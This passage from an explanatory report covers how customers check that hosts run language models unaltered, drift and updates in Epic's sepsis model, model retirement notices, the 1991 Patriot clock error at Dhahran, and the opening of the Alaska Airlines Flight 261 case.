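The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. A tester who knows the host's seed can add the same noise to the trusted copy's scores. The host should have chosen the token with the highest total. The method, Token-DiFR, subtracts the total for the token the host chose from that highest total. If "dog" has the highest total, 7.31, and the host chose "cat", with a total of 7.30, harmless rounding could explain the difference. If "cat" has a total of only 4, something is probably wrong. The tester averages these differences over many tokens.

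Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered model would score higher than one from an unaltered model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With batches of 300 tokens, the result was 0.999 for 4-bit weights and 0.92 for an 8-bit cache. With 3,000 tokens, the result for the cache rose to 0.998. With a few pages of text, a customer could therefore detect either memory-saving change.

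Small changes in temperature were harder to detect. When a host used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the method scored only 0.77, even with 10,000 tokens. It did well, however, when the tester used the same type of chip and software as the host.

The host has to let customers set the seed, and the tester has to know how the host's software uses it. Otherwise, a tester can set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, but a dishonest host could then run the full model for those requests and a compressed one for other requests. A host that wants to prove its honesty can also send a short numerical summary of the model's internal state. With these summaries, Karvonen and colleagues needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

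Gao and colleagues compare the probabilities that different hosts' versions of a model assign to tokens on 1,024 fixed prompts. Their fidelity score is 100 for identical probabilities, and they label anything below 95 "quantized or modified". The score clearly separated the 16-bit versions of gpt-oss-120B, which averaged 99.7, from the 8-bit ones, which averaged 92.1. But the hosts had sold the 8-bit versions under names such as "Turbo" or "FP8" (an 8-bit format), so the result does not show that the score would detect compression that a host hid. The reference version was also run by Cerebras, another host, rather than by OpenAI.

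Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, needs only the text of a hosted model's answers. It prompts the model for random digits or other random choices. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. A classifier learns these biases from samples of the real model and of likely substitutes. The tester needs a trusted source of the real model's answers but not its weights, so the method also works for closed models.

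IRIS can detect a host that uses a substitute model for only some of its requests. In simulations where a substitute answered 30 percent of 80 requests, IRIS detected it 85 percent of the time on average and gave false alarms 1.7 percent of the time. These figures leave out 54 of 272 pairs of models that were hard to tell apart. Detection was harder when the substitute answered in long bursts, as it might if a host switched models at busy times. In one such simulation, the detection rate fell from 100 to 77 percent. Testers should therefore spread their requests over the day.

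### What the tests found at live hosts

Zhu and colleagues ran the rank test 500 times on each of several hosts. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR at temperature zero to test five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each.

| Host | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Llama 3.2 3B | Rank test | Different in 96% of trials |
| Novita | Llama 3.2 3B | Rank test | Different in 99% of trials |
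| Hugging Face | Mistral 7B | Rank test | Different in 19% of trials |
| Nebius | Gemma 2 9B | Rank test | Different in 31% of trials |
| Groq | Llama 3.1 8B | Token-DiFR | Close to 16-bit, as advertised |
| SiliconFlow | Llama 3.1 8B | Token-DiFR | Close to 8-bit, as advertised |
| Cerebras, DeepInfra | Llama 3.1 8B | Token-DiFR | Larger difference; older prompt format |
| Hyperbolic | Llama 3.1 8B | Token-DiFR | Larger difference; cause unknown |

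Zhu and colleagues treat a detection rate above 50 percent as a significant difference. Nebius's Gemma passed at 31 percent, but that is about five times the rate for a local copy on a different chip, so the result is better described as inconclusive. MMD detected a difference in Hugging Face's Mistral in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and when Zhu and colleagues restored it, the rate fell to 21 percent.

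Cerebras and DeepInfra used an earlier prompt format for Llama with older standing instructions. Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference, and they do not claim that any of the five hosts gave worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared hosts using three open-weight models and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. The exception was Novita and WandB, which both ran Llama 3.3 70B at 16 bits. DeepInfra's 4-bit version of a DeepSeek model was very easy to distinguish from Novita's 8-bit version, but DeepInfra's and DekaLLM's versions of Mistral Nemo were just as easy to distinguish, even though both were advertised as 8-bit. The advertised number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether two hosts' versions will behave alike.

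Mistral's own service also differed from all three outside hosts of Mistral Nemo. This difference is more informative than one between two outside hosts, since customers presumably want the model as Mistral runs it, but it doesn't show that the outside versions were worse.

Honest hosts can differ a great deal depending on the software they use. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full 16-bit precision in Hugging Face's software and compared it with their standard copy in vLLM. The average difference was slightly larger than when they compressed the weights to 4 bits within vLLM. They left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model, so those results apply to hosts that use vLLM or very similar software.

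Before accusing a host of anything, a customer who finds a difference should ask about the precision of the weights and the cache, the prompt format, the sampling settings and the longest input the host accepts. The customer should then test the host on the customer's own tasks, including the longest ones, because a difference matters only if it makes the answers worse.

### Faults on a developer's own service

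Developers also make mistakes when they host their own models. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem of several faults in its service. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a fault that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens went undetected for weeks. Some people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of Claude's code had obvious syntax errors.

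Anthropic missed the fault despite having the weights, the software and the logs. Its customers couldn't have used the rank test or DiFR, which require a copy of the weights. IRIS requires a trusted source of the model's answers, and for Claude the obvious source was the faulty service. The Kimi verifier has a similar weakness because it uses Moonshot's own service as the reference. If that service developed a fault, a host that ran the model properly could get a bad score.

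A customer can partly avoid this problem by saving a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts while the service is working well, then resending the prompts every week. If the answers suddenly changed, the customer could not tell whether the cause was a fault, a new setting or a busy server, but could ask the hosting company what happened around that date.

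## Models kept in service without recommended updates

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the people and records it is used on change. Its developer may then release a better version, but deployers don't always install it. Both happened with the sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a US company that makes electronic health record software. However, the model's early failures were partly due to Epic's own claims about it.

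### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find it hard to recognize sepsis as it develops. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input, such as a laboratory result, by a fixed weight and combines the results into a score. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the hospital sets the alert threshold. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it by 2021.

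That year Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their paper in JAMA Internal Medicine, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. The model found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

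The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The share of alerts that were correct was far lower than 63 percent, though some press reports, such as Tech Brew (2021), took the AUC to mean that the model was correct 63 percent of the time.

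Most of the gap between the model's claimed and actual accuracy came from how Epic defined sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition had little clinical use.

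Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model, and that Michigan's alert threshold was low. It said a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. But Michigan's threshold was within the range Epic suggested, and raising it would have made the model miss even more cases. The threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC doesn't depend on it.

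Tuning is a better defence, but hospitals may not have been able to tune the model much. Epic said customers could tailor it to their practice. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024), discussing what appears to be the same model, says there was little opportunity to fine-tune it at the time. The weights were fixed, but both accounts could be true if hospitals could change the threshold.

Epic had recommended the model for conditions in which its published accuracy did not hold. The Michigan hospital used it for the purpose Epic sold it for, at a threshold Epic suggested, and exceeded no recommended limit that would explain the poor result.

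A second Michigan study supports the criticism. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time with data from the whole stay, but only 62 percent of the time with data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the figure fell to 53 percent, hardly better than guessing, with data from before the first order for a blood culture. A doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection, so the model's predictions may have only reflected that suspicion.

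Epic answered that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that study highly vulnerable to bias. It relied on billing codes, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

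Michigan's result was not unusual. TechTarget reports that a review of studies published up to August 2025 found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### How a model drifts

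Drift is a change over time in the data or people a model is used on, which takes the model outside its tested range without anyone deciding to use it there. A hospital can detect drift only by testing the model again. A model that suits a hospital badly from its first day has not drifted, and one good test before launch can reveal the bad fit.

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts from Epic's sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first case to 21 percent three weeks after it.

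Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which reduced the number of patients by 35 percent and left sicker people in the beds. This alone would have raised the proportion of patients with alerts, but it can't explain why the total number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and then to 1,504 two weeks later.

The study didn't measure accuracy, so some or even most of the extra alerts may have been correct. They could still have been a problem, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections, and staff were short of time. The University of Michigan switched off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. A hospital whose nurses had learned to ignore the alerts might have taken much longer to do so.

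Slower drift is harder to notice. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) studied it using data from about 50,000 intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Epic's model was not public, so they built their own models from the types of input that Epic had published. They trained these models on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. The table gives the AUC with and without the codes for patients' existing diagnoses.

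| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, all inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, no diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, no diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

By the last period, the neural network with all inputs was almost useless, mainly because the hospital had moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015. Diabetes, for example, was now recorded under a code that was not in the model's training data. The network lost much less accuracy when diagnosis codes were left out of its inputs.

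Epic's first model was also a logistic regression, so the bottom two rows are the closer comparison. They show a smaller decline, which barely changed when the codes were removed. Other changes at the hospital must have mattered more for this type of model. For example, staff took fewer laboratory samples in patients' first hours in intensive care. The study's definition of sepsis depends partly on when doctors order such samples, so the average recorded onset moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission.

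These models were reconstructions, so the figures don't measure how far Epic's own product declined, but they do show how an ordinary test can hide drift. When Yang and colleagues mixed patients from all years and chose the test patients at random, the neural network scored 0.787. A developer could honestly publish that score, but no hospital could expect the model to match it a few years later.

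Some inputs stay reliable longer than others. The score of a neural network that used mainly vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, fell only from 0.723 to 0.707 over the decade. Hospitals change their codes and laboratory practices more often than they change how they measure vital signs. A deployer that can only rarely retrain a model may do better with one that uses fewer, more stable inputs, even if a model with more inputs scores higher at launch.

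### The 2022 revision

Epic says it began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It also uses Sepsis-3, a 2016 international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition didn't exist when it developed its first model, but that model came out in 2018, so it was already using an older definition at release.

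Epic also changed its advice to recommend that hospitals train its sepsis model on their own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. A hospital that skipped this training would therefore be using the model outside the recommended limits.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had followed this advice. They set each health system's alert threshold so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

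| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, and version 2 scored higher at every site. Version 2 also matched or exceeded the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests, except at Michigan, where it fell just short. Epic's claims for version 2 have therefore held up much better than its claims for version 1. Since all four health systems had trained version 2 locally, the study doesn't show how it performs at a hospital that hasn't.

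The new model still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The AUC figures also leave out some difficult patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has had no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that is slow to run blood tests will get less from the model than its AUC suggests.

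Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two other official definitions, so hospitals should check which definition a published AUC refers to. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactic acid test, a common step when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75. Version 2 may therefore still depend somewhat on doctors' suspicions, though it still performed well when the researchers used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off.

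They found no drift between March and August 2024. This is weak reassurance, because the decline in the Boston data took years.

### Hospitals that stayed on version 1

Most organisations using Epic's sepsis models had not moved to version 2, the better model, about three years after it came out. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that in May 2025, 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2. By August, Epic counted 95 organisations on version 2, with 731 hospitals between them, and more than 100 still on version 1.

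Harris Health, a public health system in Houston, first switched on version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in December 2022, after version 2 had come out. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model on 145,885 emergency department visits in 2023. The model caught 15 percent of cases within the six-hour window that Epic recommends. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

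Ostermayer and colleagues do not explain why Harris Health chose the older version. Large organisations often spend months preparing to launch software, so Harris Health may have chosen version 1 before version 2 was available. Its patients, most of them Hispanic or Black and many poor, probably differed from the patients whose data Epic used to build the model. Training version 2 on local data might have helped correct for that difference.

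Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report a survey in which 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of the hospitals using it, 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79 percent monitored at least some after launch. Only 58 percent monitored all or most of their models, and 18 percent of respondents didn't know whether their hospital did any monitoring. Hospitals reported their own practices and only about half responded, so the true figures could well be lower.

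Monitoring can also be minimal. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions used ad hoc methods to monitor AI. One informatics specialist said that their centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then decided to check at least once a year. An annual check would have been far too slow to catch the change that COVID-19 caused in three weeks.

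It is harder to say how many hospitals retrain their models. Version 1 of the sepsis model has fixed weights, so the organisations still using it can't retrain it. Those using version 2 can, but if a hospital trained it once in 2023 and never again, its model would eventually have the same problem as the models in the Boston study.

### Snapshots and retirement notices

A hospital can keep running version 1 for as long as Epic supports it. A company that rents a general-purpose language model may have less time. Developers often offer such a model under two names. A general name leads to whichever version the developer currently recommends, so the model behind it can change from one day to the next. A name with a date or version number refers to one fixed snapshot.

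A deployer that has tested its application carefully will usually prefer the snapshot, because the test results then apply to the model its customers are using. But the application's performance can still drift. If a tax adviser builds an assistant on a snapshot and tax rates change, the model will keep giving the old rates unless the adviser supplies the new ones. Customers may also start asking about things the adviser didn't think to test.

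Developers have to keep chips available for every model version they offer, so they retire old versions. A retirement notice normally gives the date the version will stop working and recommends a replacement. A deployer that rents the model through a host may depend on the host to pass the notice on.

After the retirement date, requests that name the snapshot fail. An application whose maker missed the notice will show users an error or lose some of its features. Some applications switch automatically to another model when a request fails. This keeps them running, but nobody may have tested the other model for the purpose. That can be worse than an outage if the application gives medical or legal information.

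Replacing the snapshot's name in the software takes a few minutes, but making sure the application still works takes much longer, because the new model may respond differently to the same prompts or format its answers in a way that other software can't read. A deployer that paid to train a customised version of the old model may have to repeat the training.

Many search systems use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then look for documents whose embeddings are close to that of the question. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so when a developer retires an embedding model, the deployer has to process its entire collection again before it can search with the replacement.

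A deployer should also compare the notice period with the time it needs to test a new model. If a bank takes four months to approve a new model and the developer gives three months' notice, the bank has to start before the notice arrives. It could do this by testing each new version when it comes out, whether or not it plans to switch.

### Open-weight models and the software that runs them

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. This protects deployers from forced changes, so a hospital could run the same weights for ten years, and a researcher could repeat an old experiment exactly. But the developer also can't withdraw a faulty version, and usually has no list of who is running it.

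For example, after the engineer working with vLLM found the fault in Kimi K2's prompt files, Moonshot corrected them. Anyone who had already downloaded the files still had the fault until they learned about the correction and downloaded them again. Similarly, when Qwen released its longer-context models in July 2025, copies of the April versions stayed in use wherever their owners didn't replace them.

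The software that runs a model also needs updates. Programs such as Ollama, vLLM and Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, receive security fixes. A developer that hosts its own models can install these fixes for all its customers at once. Each deployer of an open-weight model must install them itself, even if it is a small company whose only technical employee set up the server for a trial and then left.

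Updating an outdated model server installs fixes that its maintainers have published, but may not stop the server from accepting requests from anyone on the internet. Somebody may have opened it for convenience during testing, and the owner has to restrict access to correct this. A deployer therefore needs a list of its model servers that records each machine's software version and who can reach it.

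### Reasons to delay an update

An update can break an application that works. This could easily happen with Epic's sepsis model. Michigan and Harris Health both set version 1 to alert at a score of 6. On version 2, the four health systems in the 2026 study needed thresholds between 14 and 37 to catch 60 percent of cases. At Mass General Brigham, even a threshold of 9 flagged 21 percent of all visits. A hospital that installed the better model but kept its old threshold could overwhelm its staff with alerts.

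Newer language models can also do worse at a particular job, as some newer Claude models did in Chroma's tests. A deployer therefore has to test a new version before switching to it, and testing it properly costs money. Suppose a law firm's document assistant makes errors in 5 percent of its answers, and the firm wants to know whether a new model has raised this to 8 percent. A standard formula gives the number of answers it needs from each version:

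n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.84 is the value for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The result is about 1,055 answers per version. If a lawyer takes five minutes to check each answer, checking both versions takes about 176 hours. Using the same documents for both versions can reduce the number of answers needed, but the firm may have to repeat the comparison when the next version comes out.

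Hospitals have even more to do. Mass General Brigham matched the inputs of Epic's version 2 to its own records, trained the model on about 250,000 visits and ran it silently for more than five months before considering whether to use it. A small independent hospital may have neither the records nor the staff to do this. Chang and colleagues found that independent and rural hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. Staying on version 1 may seem safer to such a hospital because its staff know how that version behaves.

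That argument holds only if someone is still measuring how the old version behaves. The old version's test results also go out of date, and Harris Health's figures show that a familiar model can perform poorly. A hospital that lacks the resources to validate version 2 might do better to switch off version 1's alerts than to keep them out of habit, particularly if most alerts arrive after doctors have already acted.

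Deployers can make switching easier by running two versions side by side. When Wong, Currey and colleagues studied the four health systems, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background. A company that uses a language model can instead keep the old model in service and send a copy of each real request to the new one. It then compares the two models' answers before it switches, without showing customers the new ones. The company pays for both models while it does this, and it must be allowed to use its customers' data in this way.

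How long a deployer can reasonably wait also depends on what the update is for. It can wait for a somewhat more accurate model, but delaying a fix for a known dangerous fault can lead to deaths, as it did when a Patriot missile battery failed in Dhahran in 1991. Security fixes for serving software are usually urgent too. They don't change the model's weights but can slightly change its answers, so the deployer should rerun its saved test prompts after installing them.

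## The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A nearby Patriot air defence battery did not fire at it. The battery's computer had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny timing error had grown throughout that time. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated for Congress, and its report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), is the fullest official account of the fault.

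### A few hours in one place

Patriot was designed to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour in a European war. A battery would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept its batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 miles per hour.

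The Army deliberately gave Patriot a new target, ballistic missiles. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error*, a student paper by Saǧlam (2016), upgrades in the 1980s had given the system some ability to intercept them. No other country had a working defence against ballistic missiles, and engineers modified the software six times during the conflict to suit the task. The longer running times, which resulted from leaving the batteries in place, got much less attention. The software engineers didn't know how long crews were running the batteries.

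### The evening of 25 February

The Scud struck at 8:32 pm, according to the US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. Of the two Patriot batteries in range, one was out of action and the other, Alpha Battery, did not track the missile. The warhead hit a warehouse where soldiers were living, many of whom had just arrived. About 100 people were injured.

The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on internal Army documents, describes how the battalion's commander watched the attack on a monitor in his bunker. He could see that the Scud was approaching and that Alpha Battery's radar wasn't tracking it. A unit further forward had already tracked the missile, so Alpha's crew was expecting it, but Saǧlam reports that they saw no sign of it on their own equipment.

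The Scud was blamed at first. One senior officer said it had begun to tumble and so no longer met the conditions for Patriot to attack it. The Army later concluded that a software fault was the most likely cause, but said it would never know for sure. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program's code and did the key calculations itself, so the fault is well established even without a recording.

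### How the error grew

When Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. It then processes only the signals from the range gate, a limited area around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and continues tracking it. Otherwise, it treats the first detection as a false alarm.

The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the system started, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. To convert this to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form:

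0.1 = 0.0001100110011001100110011… in binary

The computer stored numbers in 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a July 1992 article in SIAM News, worked out that it kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. This made the stored number too small by about one part in a million:

stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2^−20) ≈ 0.0999999046

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

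3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

The table gives GAO's figures for the error and the resulting shift in the range gate. The last column scales an Israeli measurement of a 20 percent shift after eight hours in proportion to running time.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
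| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The range gate should be centred on the target, so a 50 percent shift puts the target at the gate's edge. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift exceeded 50 percent. The shift reached that level after about 20 hours and was five times as large by 100 hours.

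The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be only about 575 metres. *The Israeli Experience Operating Patriot in the Gulf War* (Pedatzur, 1992) reports that Israeli experts measured a speed of about 2,100 metres per second at an altitude of 12 kilometres, so the table's larger shift is plausible. At either speed, the Scud was far outside the range gate.

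### A correction applied in only some places

Skeel noticed that the rounding error alone did not explain the failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the software converts both times in the same way, their errors almost cancel. Suppose one pulse comes exactly 100 hours after the system starts and the next comes a second later. With the old conversion for both, the computer gets the right interval to four decimal places:

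360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds

The remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

But one of the wartime modifications had added a more accurate way to convert the time, to help the system cope with fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one:

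360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The computer then calculated the Scud's position as if it had travelled for a third of a second longer than it had, so the radar searched too far along its path.

Skeel doesn't say who told him this, and GAO doesn't mention the incomplete change. But unlike GAO's account, his explains why such a small rounding error mattered. If he is right, an improvement to the software introduced the 20-hour limit. The original version could probably have run for 100 hours without this problem, so testing it would not have revealed the limit.

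The software also did not need to use the time since start-up. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, discusses alternatives such as the time since the current radar scan began. That number would have stayed small, so even a poor conversion would have done little harm.

### "Very long run times"

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis' experience was unusual because they assumed other crews didn't run their systems that long. They nevertheless confirmed that accuracy fell, and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not use the data to find out when the system would stop tracking Scuds, although the sum was simple:

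8 hours × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

On 21 February, the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and leave the target off-centre, and said that better software was on its way. It did not say how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. This was bad reasoning, since the crews who most needed a number were the ones running their batteries longer than the officials presumed.

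If Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours when the Scud hit, its last start was on the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. It would have passed 20 hours around midday on the 22nd and been unable to track a Scud from then until the strike, more than three days later. Iraq fired two Scuds towards Dhahran in that period, early on 23 February. One was on a harmless course and the other broke up in flight, so the attack probably gave the crew little reason to suspect a fault.

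The corrected software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh on the 24th, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence. It arrived in Dhahran on the 26th, a day after the attack. Officials blamed difficulties with wartime transport, while Saǧlam says the tapes didn't have the highest delivery priority. The delay made the message more important, because a crew could have acted on a numerical limit without waiting for a tape.

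The Seattle Times reports that the technicians sent no alert because they considered the problem minor. They probably did send a message, as GAO later reported, since GAO's account gives its date and contents, and Army officials generally agreed with the facts in that account. The technicians may not have considered such a vague message an alert. In both accounts, nobody told the crew how often to restart.

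### Whether the crew ignored a limit

Alpha Battery's crew had no clear limit on how long to run the system. Ladkin points out that GAO never says whether Patriot's requirements included a maximum running time. The plan to operate for only a few hours at each site was not such a limit, because it was meant to keep the enemy from finding the battery. A crew ordered to stay in one place could reasonably assume that the plan no longer applied.

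Crews usually switched their computers off briefly after several hours, according to the Army documents, but nobody then understood that this kept the system accurate. In *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992), the House Committee on Government Operations found no fault with the troops who operated Patriot.

The battery had run for 100 hours, which was outside the tested range, but the crew had neither an enforced limit nor a usable recommended one. After the failure, the Army ran an endurance test to check whether long running times caused other problems.

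The crew could perhaps have asked what "very long" meant. But the message described an off-centre target, which sounds much less serious than a battery that can't track Scuds at all. Switching off also carried an obvious risk. On 16 February, while the Patriot battery at Al Jubayl was down for maintenance, a Scud landed in the harbour about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier. At Dhahran on the 25th, the other battery in range was already out of action, so even a short restart would have left a gap in the defences.

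A restart set the clock back to zero and interrupted cover for only 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have interrupted cover for at most four and a half minutes a day, and where several batteries were working, they could have taken turns. A crew that knew the system would fail after 20 hours would almost certainly have accepted this. Without that number, the crew had to weigh a definite loss of cover against an unspecified loss of accuracy.

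The Army already had enough information to warn crews to restart the system at least every eight hours, because it would not track Scuds after about 20 hours without a restart. The 20-hour estimate did not need to be exact, since crews could restart well before then. OpenAI's 2025 warning about long conversations with ChatGPT similarly gave no number of messages.

Saǧlam suggests a forced restart after 15 hours, with a warning to the crew two hours earlier. This would have protected crews who never read the message. But a restart at a fixed time could come in the middle of an attack, so it would have been safer to let the crew postpone it. The computer was already counting the time since its last start, and the software could have used that count to trigger the warning.

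### Whether accurate software would have saved the barracks

With an accurate clock, Alpha Battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but it might well have missed. The House Committee on Government Operations found a strong case that Patriots hit only 9 percent of the Scud warheads they engaged in the war. The Army claimed a higher rate, but had high confidence in only 25 percent.

Patriot missed partly because the Army was exceeding another of its design limits. Pedatzur reports that its warhead worked at closing speeds of up to about 2,100 metres per second. At an altitude of 12 kilometres, a Patriot and a Scud approached each other at 3,500 to 3,600 metres per second, so the Patriot's warhead exploded after the Scud's warhead had passed. Engineers changed the software to set it off earlier, but this didn't improve the results in Israel. The timing error at Dhahran therefore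 deprived the soldiers of a chance of protection, though probably not a large one.

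## Airlines that stretched or postponed manufacturers' maintenance

Unlike the Patriot crew at Dhahran, airlines are given numerical limits, because an aircraft's manufacturer recommends how many hours it may fly before mechanics grease, measure or replace each part. Between 1987 and 1996, Alaska Airlines repeatedly lengthened two of these intervals for one part of its McDonnell Douglas MD-80 jets, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted the changes. On 31 January 2000, that part failed on Flight 261, which was flying from Puerto Vallarta in Mexico to San Francisco and Seattle. The aircraft crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

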